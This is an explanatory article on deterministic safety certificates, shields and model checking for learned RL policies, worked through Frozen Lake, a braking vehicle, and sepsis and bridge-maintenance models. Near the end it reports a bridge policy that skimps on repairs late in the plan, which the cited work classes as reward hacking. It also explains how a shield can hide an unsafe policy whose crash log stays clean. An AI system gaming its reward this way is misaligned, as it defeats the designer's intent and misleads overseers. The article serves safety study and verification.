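# Deterministic safety certificates for learned policies in small discrete environments

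## What does it mean to certify that a learned policy is safe?

A safety certificate for a learned policy is a checkable proof that, under stated assumptions, the policy never takes an unsafe action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In reinforcement learning, a program learns this rule by trial and error. It acts in an environment, collects rewards, and adjusts the rule to collect more. The rule is now usually a neural network, a long formula with thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training.

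Engineers cannot tell what the network will do from its weights. They can watch it act, but trials alone cannot rule out failures that occur only under rare conditions (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026, *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*). Formal verification instead produces a mathematical proof that settles whether the network has an important property, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) describe it in *No Soundness in the Real World*. Verifying a policy therefore requires stating exactly what the property is. That takes a few definitions, which are easiest to grasp in an environment small enough to go through by hand.

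### A lake with sixteen cells

In Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake* a player crosses a frozen lake from a start cell to a goal cell and must not fall into a hole on the way. (Gymnasium is an open-source library of practice environments for reinforcement learning.) The standard small map has four rows and four columns:

```
         col 0   col 1   col 2   col 3
row 0      S       F       F       F
row 1      F       H       F       H
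row 2      F       F       F       H
row 3      H       F       F       G
```

S is the start, G the goal, F frozen ice and H a hole. Counting rows and columns from zero, the holes are at (1,1), (1,3), (2,3) and (3,0). The player can move left, down, right or up, and a move against the edge leaves the player in place. A run ends when the player reaches the goal or a hole, or after 100 moves. By default the ice is slippery, and the player sometimes slides sideways. Gymnasium lets the user turn slipping off so that the player always moves in the chosen direction. Slipping is off for now because it changes both the counts and the guarantee.

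The usual mathematical model of such a game is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It lists the states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A full definition also includes a reward (here +1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise), a discount on later rewards, and a rule for where runs begin. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) represents an MDP as a graph, with a node for each state and edges for the actions. On the lake, the state is the player's cell, so the graph has sixteen nodes, and if the player can't slip, each action leads to exactly one next cell. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action, not on the player's earlier route. This is a large part of what makes it possible to prove safety state by state, because a move at (1,2) can be checked without knowing how the player got there.

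Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, trained a small network to play this game. Its input has a 1 for the player's cell, a 0 for every other cell, and a label for the map in play. The input passes through two layers of 64 units each to four outputs, one score per action. The network has more than 5,000 weights, while the game has sixteen cells. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so an action with a higher score always gets a higher probability.

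Suppose that at (1,2), the cell between two holes, a network gives left a score of 0.2, down 2.1, right 1.7 and up 0.4. The probabilities are then about 0.07, 0.50, 0.33 and 0.09. Under greedy deployment the player always takes the action with the highest score, which here is down, a safe move. Under sampled deployment the player draws an action at random with these probabilities, so on about 41% of visits to the cell it moves left or right into a hole. The same weights therefore give two policies, and only the greedy one is safe here. In the terms of *Connecting Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the sampling policy is stochastic and the greedy one is deterministic, a special case in which a single action has all the probability. Anisimov and colleagues certify greedy deployment. They call it a standard assumption about how people use a trained policy, and it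 means they don't have to analyze random draws.

### Nine unsafe moves

An unsafe state is one that counts as a safety violation. On the lake, these are the four holes. Anisimov and colleagues define an unsafety labelling function, U, where U(s, a) = 1 if action *a* in state *s* has a nonzero chance of producing an unsafe state at the next step, and U(s, a) = 0 otherwise. This is strict, since a chance of one in a million gets the same label as certainty. But writing U down can take much less knowledge than a full model of the environment would. To label every move on the lake, an engineer only needs to know that moving towards an adjacent hole is unsafe and that no other move is.

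A state is safety-critical if at least one of the actions available there is unsafe. The safe action set of a state contains the actions that U labels 0. Of the sixteen cells, four are holes and one is the goal, where the run ends and there is nothing left to choose. Eleven frozen cells remain, counting the start, and eight of them are safety-critical:

| Cell | Unsafe actions | Safe action set |
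|---|---|---|
| (0,1) | down | left, right, up |
| (0,3) | down | left, right, up |
| (1,0) | right | left, down, up |
| (1,2) | left, right | down, up |
| (2,0) | down | left, right, up |
| (2,1) | up | left, down, right |
| (2,2) | right | left, down, up |
| (3,1) | left | down, right, up |

Eleven cells with four actions each make 44 state-action pairs, and nine of the 44 are unsafe, because (1,2) contributes two. The start cell, (0,2) and (3,2) touch no hole, so the player can do anything there without risk. (The goal does lie next to a hole, but nobody moves from the goal.)

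The property to prove is now short. In every safety-critical state, the action with the highest score must belong to the safe action set:

argmax_a π(a | s) ∈ A_safe(s)  for every s in S_sc

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy assigns to action *a* in state *s*, argmax selects the most probable action, A_safe(s) is the set of safe actions in *s*, and S_sc is the set of safety-critical states, of which this map has eight.

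A policy that fixed one action per cell at random would satisfy this property about one time in fifteen, since its chance of picking a safe action is three in four at seven of the critical cells and one in two at (1,2). The property doesn't require the policy to succeed. A policy that always moves left in the start cell and has a safe action for each of the eight critical cells counts as perfectly safe, even though it never leaves the start cell. The property is also stricter than a user might think necessary, because it covers all eight critical cells, including any that the player never visits.

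### What a clean test record is worth

The obvious alternative to a proof is a test, which runs the policy many times and counts the falls. If there are none, how much does that establish about the policy's safety?

Suppose that each run fails with some unknown probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence limit on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, give the exact limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large *n* this is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the "rule of three". After 3,000 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is still about one in 1,000. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million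 clean runs.

Medicine has long faced this problem. Carter and Woolson warn researchers who run small early trials against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a handful of patients came to no harm. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes applying the same rule to side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials.

Testing a learned policy can require an impractical number of trials. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. To be reasonably confident that its car crashes less often than that, the company would have to drive at least 100 million test miles, or about 300 million for 95% confidence by the rule of three. They also trained a simulated humanoid to stay on its feet. After 300,000 training episodes (an episode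 is one run), it still fell about once in every 110,000 episodes. A tester who watched 10,000 episodes would have had about a 90% chance of seeing no falls.

Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict which starting positions would lead to a fall, then tested those positions. The network learned from data on earlier, clumsier versions of the same figure. In the median case, this method found a fall in about 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing. It is a very good way to find faults, but when it finds none, the tester still does not know whether any exist.

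On the lake without slipping, the rule of three overstates what testing shows. The player always starts at the same cell, a greedy policy always makes the same choice in a given cell, and the ice always responds in the same way. Every run is therefore identical, and three thousand runs give no more information than one. Suppose the policy goes down, down, right, down, right, right. It reaches the goal and passes through four critical cells, (1,0), (2,0), (2,1) and (3,1), but the test establishes nothing about its choices in the other four. The policy might send the player into a hole from (1,2), and nobody would find out until a run started somewhere else, the ice became slippery, or further training changed the route.

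Anisimov and colleagues found policies like this in another environment, Poisoned Apple, a grid in which the player collects good apples and should avoid poisoned ones. They took policies that were safe on one layout and retrained them on another without any safeguard. Back on the original layout, the retrained policies chose safely in only 93% of the critical states, averaged over ten repetitions of the experiment. Yet all their runs there were safe, so a tester who looked only at the runs would have passed every policy.

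A complete check of the lake instead takes the eight critical cells one at a time, computes the network's four scores in each, and checks whether the highest-scored action is in the safe action set. If it is in all eight cells, the greedy policy cannot choose an unsafe action anywhere, because the other three frozen cells have no unsafe actions. The result holds wherever on the ice a run begins. Because it doesn't rely on sampling, it needs no confidence level and leaves no residual risk of one in 1,000. The remaining doubt is about the assumptions, such as whether the map is right and whether the deployed player is greedy.

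### Sound and complete

A program that carries out such checks is called a verifier. It can go wrong by passing an unsafe policy or by failing to pass a safe one. Szász and colleagues let a verifier return true, false or unknown. They call it sound if the property holds whenever it returns true, and complete if it returns true whenever the property holds. *FAME (2026)*, a paper on explaining the decisions of neural networks, describes soundness as the absence of false positives and completeness as the absence of false negatives.

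Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve without the other. A program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound because it never certifies anything, and one that answers "true" to everything is complete. Testing can also be complete without being sound. Szász and colleagues observe that a search for counterexamples which answers "true" whenever it finds none is complete, provided that it searches the network as deployed, because it cannot find a counterexample where none exists. On the lake, a policy that satisfies the property will pass any number of test runs, but some policies that violate it will pass them too.

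For safety, soundness matters more than completeness, because an unsound verifier can certify a policy that sends the player into a hole, while an incomplete one only fails to certify some safe policies. People accept incompleteness usually because an exact answer takes too much computation or has the wrong mathematical form for their purpose. Anisimov and colleagues illustrate incompleteness with a state that has five actions, only one of them safe. The policy gives the safe action a probability of 0.25 and each of the others 0.1875, so the greedy choice is safe. A check that certifies the state only if the safe action has more than half of the probability is sound, because such an action must outrank every other. But the check returns "unknown" for this policy, because 0.25 is less than a half.

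Directly comparing the highest-scored action with the safe action set has no such gap. Anisimov and colleagues describe this check as sound and complete, assuming that no two actions tie for the highest score. On the lake, it always returns a yes or a no, and a no comes with the cell and the move that failed.

Still, the check is complete only for the property as stated. The policy that walks safely down the left side of the map but would step into a hole from (1,2) correctly fails the check because the property covers (1,2), even though no run from the start cell would end in a hole. Marzari and colleagues therefore distinguish step-wise verification, which checks a single decision in a given state, from multi-step verification, which checks whether any run can reach an unsafe state. The certificate for the lake is step-wise, and whether safe single steps guarantee a safe run depends on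 the environment.

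## Does avoiding unsafe actions one step at a time keep the whole run safe?

The certificate for the lake covers single decisions, but a user wants to know whether the player will get through a whole run without falling in. A short proof shows that a run is safe if every decision in it is safe. The proof assumes that a safe action is always available, which is true on the lake but not in many other environments.

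### From one step to the whole run

A run never enters an unsafe state if it starts in a state s₀ that is not unsafe and, in every state it visits, the policy takes an action that the labelling function U marks 0.

The proof is by induction. The initial state is not unsafe, by assumption. Suppose that s_t, the state at step *t*, is not unsafe. The policy takes an action a_t with U(s_t, a_t) = 0. By the definition of U, this action has no chance of producing an unsafe state at the next step, so s_{t+1} is not unsafe either. Therefore no state in the run is unsafe.

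The proof requires a greedy action marked 0 in every frozen cell, and the certificate for the lake provides this. Because the risk at each step is exactly zero, a player who starts on the ice never falls in, however long the run. Even a small risk would add up over many steps. A policy with a one in 1,000 risk of failure at each step would have about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 steps.

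The argument fails if the run reaches a state s_t where every action is unsafe. The run may have had no violations so far, since s_t is not itself a violation. But no action a_t satisfies U(s_t, a_t) = 0, so we can no longer rule out a violation at s_{t+1}.

Under the check from the lake example, every policy fails if even one state has no safe action. If an engineer excludes such states because no policy could do better there, the check can pass a policy that leads into them.

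### A vehicle that brakes too late

A vehicle moves along a row of cells numbered from 0 and crashes if it reaches cell 5 or beyond. Its state consists of its cell *x* and its speed *v*, which can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. At each step it can brake (lowering its speed by 1), keep its speed, or accelerate (raising it by 1), and then it moves forward by the new speed. Braking at speed 0 or accelerating at speed 3 leaves the speed unchanged.

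Suppose the vehicle is at x = 2 with v = 3. If it keeps its speed, it reaches cell 5 and crashes. If it brakes, it moves two cells to x = 4 with v = 2 and does not crash. U therefore marks braking as safe, and a policy that brakes in this state passes the check. But from x = 4 with v = 2, even braking moves the vehicle one more cell, into cell 5, so every action leads to a crash.

A state like this is a dead end. It is not itself unsafe, but no choice of actions is guaranteed to avoid an unsafe state. The vehicle's earlier state, x = 2 with v = 3, is also a dead end, even though one of its actions is labeled safe.

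The vehicle can reach a state where a crash is unavoidable even if it didn't start in one. If it starts at rest in cell 0, then accelerates, keeps its speed and accelerates again, it passes through cells 1 and 2 and arrives in cell 4 at speed 2. None of those three moves has any chance of an immediate crash, but the fourth move crashes whichever action the policy chooses.

A label would have to account for the vehicle's full stopping distance. A vehicle that brakes at every move from speed *v* covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 cells before it stops, so a state here is a dead end exactly when x + v(v − 1)/2 is more than 4. If higher speeds were possible, a vehicle at speed 10 would need 45 cells to stop, while its next move would cover at most 11. A one-step label would therefore start marking moves as unsafe far too late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh,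 Bloem and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point with a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before anything abnormal has happened.

The lake without slipping has no dead ends. Each of its eight critical cells has at least two safe actions, and each of those leaves the player on ice or at the goal, where the run ends. Moving the holes around would not create a trap either, because steps on the lake are reversible: a player who has just walked from one frozen cell to another can walk back. The start cell is the one cell the player may not have walked onto, but it lies in a corner, where a move against the edge leaves the player in place. The vehicle cannot take a move back in this way, since its speed carries over from one move to the next. (On slippery ice the argument fails, because a player who tries to step back may slide into a hole.)

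### Computing the largest safe set

The remedy is to find all the dead ends beforehand and forbid every move that can lead to one. The states that are left form the largest safe set, the biggest set of states within which some policy can stay for ever without any chance of a violation. The algorithm is short:

1. Let W be the set of all states that are not unsafe.
2. Remove from W every state that has no action whose possible outcomes all lie in W.
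3. Repeat step 2 until a round removes nothing.

A state in which the run ends safely, such as the goal on the lake, counts as leading only to itself.

The vehicle has five cells and four speeds, so W starts with 20 states. The first round removes three of them, x = 4 with v = 2, x = 3 with v = 3, and x = 4 with v = 3, because every action there crashes at once. The state x = 2 with v = 3 survives this round, since braking leads to x = 4 with v = 2, which was still in W when the round began. The second round removes it. The third round removes nothing, and the algorithm stops with 16 states. In the chart below a dot marks a state in the largest safe set, and a number gives the round that removed the state:

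```
         x=0   x=1   x=2   x=3   x=4
v=0       .     .     .     .     .
v=1       .     .     .     .     .
v=2       .     .     .     .     1
v=3       .     .     2     1     1
```

The algorithm removes all the dead ends and nothing else. Every state in W has an action that is certain to lead to a state in W, so a policy that always takes such an action stays in W forever, by the earlier induction with W in place of the set of states that are not unsafe. The algorithm removes a state only when each of its actions might lead to an unsafe state or to one already removed. Tracing those outcomes back round by round shows that no policy can rule out a violation from a removed state.

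The engineer can now write a stricter label, which marks an action unsafe if it might take the vehicle out of W. Of the 48 state-action pairs in the vehicle's 16 remaining states, the one-step label marks seven as unsafe and the new label marks 15. The number of critical states among the 16 rises from five to ten. One new critical state is x = 0 with v = 3, where the crash is still five cells away but the only safe action is to brake. Every state in W has at least one safe action under the new label, which closes the gap in the proof. A policy that passes the check in all 16 states never crashes if it starts in one of them.

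Each round except the last removes at least one state, so an environment with *n* states needs at most *n* + 1 rounds. A program that re-examines every transition in every round may therefore do about *n* times more work than necessary. Working backwards is faster. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that starts with the unsafe states and repeatedly adds the states from which the environment can force a move into the set, whatever the policy does. Its running time is linear in the size of the graph. The vehicle's 20 states have 60 transitions between them, so the computation is trivial.

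The algorithm's main drawback is that, unlike the one-step label, it needs the possible outcomes of every action in every state, though not their probabilities. Alshiekh and colleagues allow a coarse, finite model of the environment, as long as it covers everything that the real one can do. Könighofer and colleagues add that the model can leave out whatever doesn't affect safety, such as the temperature and the destination for a delivery drone that must not hit buildings.

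### Finding the decision at fault

We can also use the largest safe set to find which decision caused a failure. Suppose a policy drives the vehicle from rest into the crash by the route above: accelerate, keep, accelerate, crash. The mistake was accelerating at x = 2 with v = 1, where the vehicle could have kept its speed or braked. By the last decision, at x = 4 with v = 2, no action could have prevented the crash.

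*Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a method for testing learned policies. It distinguishes failures that another policy could have avoided, such as accelerating towards a wall, from failures that no policy could have ruled out, such as another object crashing into the car. A state is a bug if the tested policy may fail from there even though a safe policy exists. The vehicle's first three states are all bugs, including two in which the policy's choice was harmless. The paper therefore also defines a fault, which is a decision that can lead from a state where a safe policy exists to one where none does. The second acceleration is the only fault in the vehicle's run. When outcomes are random, one run can contain several faults, because the policy may enter a state where no safe policy exists, get out by luck, and then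 enter another.

Their method has three stages. The first is fuzzing, a software-testing technique in which a program searches for inputs that cause a failure. The fuzzer follows the policy and, when an action has several possible outcomes, looks ahead and favours those that seem closest to a violation. Jain and colleagues found many more unsafe runs this way than by sampling outcomes uniformly. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025), other fuzzers for learned policies also beat random testing in every case study except Lunar Lander, a simulated landing craft.

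The second stage searches for a safe alternative policy from each state on an unsafe run. The search can be limited to policies that differ from the learned one at most *r* times in any run. If it succeeds with r = 1, changing a single decision is enough to prevent the failure. The limited search is sound but incomplete, since it can miss safe policies that differ more often. The third stage works backwards along the run to locate the faults, reusing what has already been proved about later states.

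Jain and colleagues developed TarjanSafe, a search that decides whether a state is safe. It tries one action, follows the possible outcomes, and backtracks to try another if it finds a violation. It can stop when it finds a closed loop with no violations, because a policy can stay in the loop forever. TarjanSafe often found safe policies very quickly. Proving that no safe policy exists was harder, and an older algorithm for MDPs did better on the most difficult instances.

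Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, then proved that TarjanSafe can take time exponential in the number of states. They built a chain of layers with two states in each, where every action may lead to either state of the next layer. A chain with *d* layers has only 2d + 2 states but 2^d paths, and TarjanSafe has to go through all of them. A chain with 40 layers has 82 states and more than a trillion paths.

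They compared it with two alternatives, Prop-U and iPI. Prop-U is the backward version of the largest-safe-set algorithm. iPI, their new method, starts from some policy, tries to prove it safe, and changes the policy's choices only where the proof fails. In the table, *n* is the number of states, *m* the total number of actions across all states, and *b* the largest number of outcomes an action can have. The best cases assume a safe policy exists.

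| Algorithm | Work in the best case | Work in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| TarjanSafe | states visited by the smallest safe policy | exponential |
| Prop-U | number of unsafe states | proportional to b × m |
| iPI | states visited by the smallest safe policy | at most proportional to b × m × n |

Prop-U has the best worst case of the three methods, but on the test problems it ran out of memory while listing the unsafe states, before it had removed a single dead end. These problems had up to 80 integer variables with values up to about 70, which allows roughly 10^147 combinations. Storing the sets of states more compactly did not fix this. The other two methods check one state at a time instead of building the whole set, and a small loop of safe moves is often enough to settle whether a state is a dead end.

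The iPI variants decided almost every case within a second. On scaled-up versions of the problems Jain and colleagues used, iPI and TarjanSafe did about equally well. On a version of the game Flappy Bird in which a bird must dodge obstacles forever, iPI's advantage in confirming that states were safe grew exponentially. The policies tested were networks with the same number and size of hidden layers as the network Anisimov and colleagues trained on the lake.

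This precisely diagnoses any failure the fuzzer finds, but like other testing, it doesn't certify the policy. For the vehicle, it makes more sense to compute all 16 safe states and check the policy in each.

### Enforcing the set while the policy runs

A component called a shield can also use the largest safe set to block a policy's unsafe actions as they come up, without checking the policy itself. Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield beforehand by treating the environment as an opponent that may pick any outcome the model allows. The shield permits exactly those actions that keep the system in the set of states from which the opponent cannot force a violation. In a finite environment, this set is the largest safe set.

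A shield can be placed in one of two positions. A preemptive shield acts before the decision and gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. At x = 2 with v = 1, the vehicle's list would contain "brake" and "keep", and the policy would take whichever scores higher. A post-posed shield acts after the decision and replaces the chosen action only if it is unsafe. In both positions the shield interferes as little as possible, so the policy acts freely until it picks a move that could leave the safe set. Könighofer and colleagues note that no shield can exist where there is no safe action. The shield therefore has to be in place before the vehicle enters a dead end.

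A shield also works during training, when a learner chooses actions partly at random and a certificate for greedy deployment does not cover its behaviour. Könighofer and colleagues trained a drone to deliver packages on a grid shared with a second drone, which they modelled as trying to collide with it. The drone eventually learned to avoid collisions without a shield, but only after many violations. Adding a shield prevented every violation and let the drone learn the task in a fraction of the time, because the shield handled the hard part, which was avoiding collisions.

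*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the interference need not reduce long-run performance. The paper studies safety filters, which are similar to shields and also work when states are continuous quantities such as position and speed. If the filter intervenes only when an action would leave the largest safe set, a policy trained with it can come as close as desired to the best reward that any safe policy achieves. The result holds only if the policy keeps running with the filter after training.

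In one set of experiments, a simulated car had to drive to a goal or follow a circle without touching walls or pillars. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by an emergency stop, and allowed the action only if the stop succeeded. It allowed no violations in either task across five training runs. Another filter relied on a neural network's estimate of which states were safe, and it allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred with the two unfiltered methods tested. So a filter can guarantee safety only if the set of states it treats as safe is correct.

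### A shield or a certified policy?

The main argument for shields is that the proof does not depend on the network. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, attach a simple backup controller to a learned policy and verify the controller, which is usually much easier than verifying the network. The same proof then covers any policy behind the shield, trained or not. Their own guarantee is probabilistic because their shield has to learn how the system behaves. A certificate, by contrast, applies to one set of weights. If further training changes the weights, an engineer has to check the policy again, unless the training method itself preserves safety, as Anisimov and colleagues' SafeAdapt is meant to do.

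A shield, however, has to run at every step. Goodall and Belardinelli report that when they invoke their shield at each step, its computation dominates training time, because it has to predict how the system would move over many steps. A small discrete environment requires far less computation. The vehicle's shield is a table with 16 rows, and checking the vehicle's policy again after an update means running the network on at most 16 inputs, so neither approach is much faster here. It matters more that the shield stays attached and reads the state correctly. The guarantee is lost if somebody copies the network into another system without the shield.

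A shield can also hide that a policy has become unsafe. Consider a policy that always accelerates, behind a post-posed shield that replaces every unsafe action with braking. Starting from rest, the vehicle accelerates to x = 1 and then to x = 3 at speed 2. From then on the shield overrules every decision, so the vehicle brakes to x = 4, brakes again, and stands still. The crash log would be empty, just as it would be for a careful policy, so only a log of the shield's interventions would distinguish the two.

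Training behind a filter can even encourage this. In the setup of Oh and colleagues, a blocked action earns the same reward as the action that replaces it, so training doesn't discourage the learner from proposing it. Könighofer and colleagues mention subtracting reward for risky actions as a possible countermeasure.

Overruling a policy may also leave it unable to complete its task. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on a small grid and then put obstacles across its usual route. Without a shield, the policy ran into them. A shield that replaced unsafe moves with stopping prevented this, but the policy never reached the goal. A shield that looked one step further ahead and adjusted how the policy ranked its moves found a way round, but each step took about 1.15 seconds, compared with 0.72 for a policy retrained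 on the new grid. These results don't really favour certificates, because a certificate for the old grid would no longer have applied once the obstacles appeared, and a certified policy can also get stuck, since standing still is safe.

The choice between a shield and a certificate depends mostly on when the policy must be safe. If the policy explores while it operates, it needs a shield. If it has finished learning and must be safe without a shield, a certificate is the better fit, and in a small environment it takes almost no computation.

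An engineer can also use both a certificate and a shield. If both are based on the same set, a shield that interferes as little as possible never blocks the certified policy's actions. Any intervention would then be a warning, for example that someone has changed the weights or that the system is sampling its actions instead of taking the best one. But if the model used to compute the set is wrong, the certificate and the shield share the error, and the vehicle may crash without the shield intervening.

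## How does exact enumeration check a trained network?

Exact enumeration runs the trained network in every relevant state. A label check covers every state in which some action is unsafe, while a reachability check covers only the states that the policy can reach from a given start. Both are short programs that don't depend on the training method, but a pass means something different in each.

### The label check

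The earlier check of the lake's eight critical cells was a label check. As a program, it looks like this:

```
for each state s in which the run can continue:
    safe = the actions in s that U marks 0
    if safe contains every action in s: skip s
    best = the action with the highest score in network(s)
    if best is not in safe:
        return "no", together with s and best
return "yes"
```

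Anisimov and colleagues define U as a rule that a computer can evaluate, so a program can apply it to every state and nobody has to write out the states and labels by hand. On the lake, the check takes 44 label look-ups, one for each state-action pair, and then eight runs of the network. If the program continues after a failure, it can also report the share of critical states in which the policy is safe, which they call the critical-state safety rate. A certificate requires a rate of exactly 1, so a policy that is safe in only seven of the eight critical cells doesn't qualify.

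A "yes" proves that the greedy policy never takes an action that U marks unsafe, whatever state the run starts in, because the program doesn't use a starting state. The vehicle has dead ends, so the engineer would use the stricter label based on the largest safe set and run the network on the ten critical states among the 16 in that set.

The label check uses no probabilities, and once the engineer has written U, it doesn't use transitions either. Because it checks each decision separately, it can't determine, for example, how likely a blood bank is to run out of stock within three months.

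### The reachability check

The reachability check begins at the start state and follows the policy wherever chance might take it:

```
reached = {start}
waiting = {start}
while waiting is not empty:
    take a state s out of waiting
    if the run ends in s: skip s
    best = the action with the highest score in network(s)
    for each state t that can follow best in s:
        record the transition from s to t and its probability
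        if t is not in reached: add t to reached and to waiting
give the recorded transitions to a model checker
```

The loop must end because there are finitely many states and each enters the waiting set at most once. The recorded transitions form the induced Markov chain, in which the policy determines how actions are chosen, leaving only random transitions between states.

Suppose a policy crosses the lake by going down, down, right, down, right, right. If the player can't slip, the program runs the network in six cells, records six transitions and stops at the goal. None of the cells is a hole, so a player who starts in the usual place never falls in. The program never runs the network at (1,2), so a policy that would step into a hole from there still passes the reachability check, though it fails the label check.

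The reachability check also handles dead ends without first constructing a labelling function or a largest safe set. It needs only a way to recognize a crash and list the states that can follow each action. For the vehicle that accelerates, keeps its speed and accelerates again, the program reaches the crash after running the network four times. To cover several starting states, an engineer can add an artificial one that leads to each of them.

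To turn the chain into a probability, let x(s) be the probability that a run from state *s* ever enters an unsafe state. Then x(s) is 1 if *s* is unsafe, and 0 if no path from *s* leads to an unsafe state. For every other state it is the average over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities:

x(s) = Σ_t P(s, t) · x(t)

The model checker solves these equations for all the states together. The risk is zero only when no path leads from the start to an unsafe state, and a graph search can prove this without calculating probabilities. If an engineer misjudges how often the ice is slippery, the computed probability of falling will be wrong, but a proof of zero risk still holds as long as the model includes every outcome that can happen.

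### COOL-MC

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that automates the reachability check. The tool connects OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, to Storm, a program for model checking systems with random outcomes. The user describes the environment as an MDP in PRISM, a modelling language for such systems, and trains a policy either in this model or in a separate Gym environment. Storm then builds the induced Markov chain, running the network at each new state. The user can run this check at any stage of training. COOL-MC doesn't assume that the Gym environment and the PRISM model match, so its proofs apply to the PRISM model.

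On slippery ice, the trained policy for the lake had a 0.18 probability of falling in. The analysis also showed that it falls only at (1,2), where it moves left, towards a hole. This is the better choice because each move has a one in three chance of going as intended and a one in three chance of sliding to each side. Moving left puts the player in a hole a third of the time, while moving down does so two thirds of the time because there is a hole on each side.

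Users write their questions in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which can express time limits and the order of events. Gross (2026) uses it in *COOL-MC*, a later paper, to check a trained policy that decides how many platelets a blood bank orders. Platelets keep for only about five days. The probability that the stock would run out within 200 steps, or 100 days, was 2.9%. In a second query, the probability that it would run out without first dropping below five units was 1.5%. About half of the shortages would therefore come without a warning that staff could act on.

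A reported probability of 0 certifies safety only if it is exact, not rounded. Gross and colleagues used the tool on a simulated taxi that has to deliver passengers without running out of fuel, and they report a probability of 0 that the tank runs empty. The chain has 252 states and 507 transitions, so chance still affects where the taxi goes. They give their other probabilities to two decimal places, so this 0 may be rounded. In the platelet model, the best possible policy runs out of stock with a probability of about 3 in 10 billion, which would also round to 0 even though no policy can rule out a shortage. Anyone who wants a deterministic certificate from a model checker should find out whether an unsafe state is reachable at all.

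### A sepsis policy with the best possible survival rate

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) examines a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model is a public benchmark based on the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients. It has 717 states, nearly all of which represent groups of patients in a similar condition. An artificial initial state leads to each group with a probability proportional to how often new patients belonged to it. Each of the 25 actions combines one of five doses of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

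This model is small enough for Storm to analyse without fixing a policy. Across all policies, the probability of survival ranges from 0.633 to 0.8751. If death counts as the unsafe state, no policy can have a deterministic certificate, because about one patient in eight dies even under the best one. The bounds still show how much of the risk could depend on the policy. The analysis also shows that no policy can bring the probability of severe organ dysfunction below 0.4428.

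Gross trained a network to imitate the optimal policy Storm had found, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, using a shield that replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. With the trained policy fixed, all 717 states were still reachable, but the number of transitions fell from 112,821 to 35,045. The survival probability was 0.8751, the highest possible. The training had used the optimal policy from the beginning, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

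Further queries showed that about 22% of patients survive without the policy ever giving them fluid or vasopressors. More than half receive the maximum dose of fluid without vasopressors at some point, and about 10% receive the maximum dose of both.

Gross also removed one input at a time from the network, rebuilt the chain and recomputed the survival probability. The most worrying result was that this probability fell furthest when the network lacked the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. In a second test, which shuffled the values of each input, the previous dose was the most influential input in 93.4% of the states. The policy may therefore have learned to follow the previous dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. This works in the model, where earlier doses and the patient's condition are correlated, but it could fail for patients in whom they aren't.

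The perfect survival probability could not have revealed this. Reading the result as medical evidence would also be a mistake, because the records date from 2001 to 2012, the 716 groups lose much of the detail about individual patients, and the benchmark's creators warn against using it to guide treatment.

### A bridge policy that neglects the end of the plan

*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) models three bridges that share a repair budget over 20 years. Each bridge has a condition from 9 (excellent) down to 0 (failed) and starts between 7 and 9. Without maintenance, it loses at most one level a year. Every year the policy chooses nothing, minor maintenance, major maintenance or replacement for each bridge, at a cost of 0, 1, 2 or 4 units respectively. The budget is 10 units for each four-year period, and unspent money does not carry over.

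The full model has 156,579 states and about 50.9 million transitions. Under the trained policy, the chain for the question of whether a bridge fails has 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions. Building and checking it took 51 seconds. Gross asked four questions about the 20-year plan:

| Event | Probability under the trained policy | Lowest possible probability |
|---|---|---|
| A bridge fails | 3.55% | 0 |
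| A bridge falls to condition 2 or lower | 11.9% | 0 |
| A bridge falls to poor condition | 36.2% | 0 |
| The budget runs out | about 1 in 850,000 | 0 |

The zeros in the last column mean that, unlike in the sepsis case, some policy never lets a bridge fail. A certificate is therefore possible in principle, but the trained network does not qualify for one. At the start, a failure is also at least seven years away, which leaves plenty of time for repairs.

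Two experiments suggest what went wrong. In one, Gross replaced the year in the network's input with a false one, so that the policy always acted as if the last four years of the plan had begun. The failure probability rose from 3.55% to 7.5%. The policy earned reward for each year in which all the bridges stood, and more reward the less it spent. A failure after the 20 years did not reduce its reward, and the policy had learned to cut back on repairs towards the end. Gross classes this as reward hacking, in which a policy collects reward in a way the designer did not intend.

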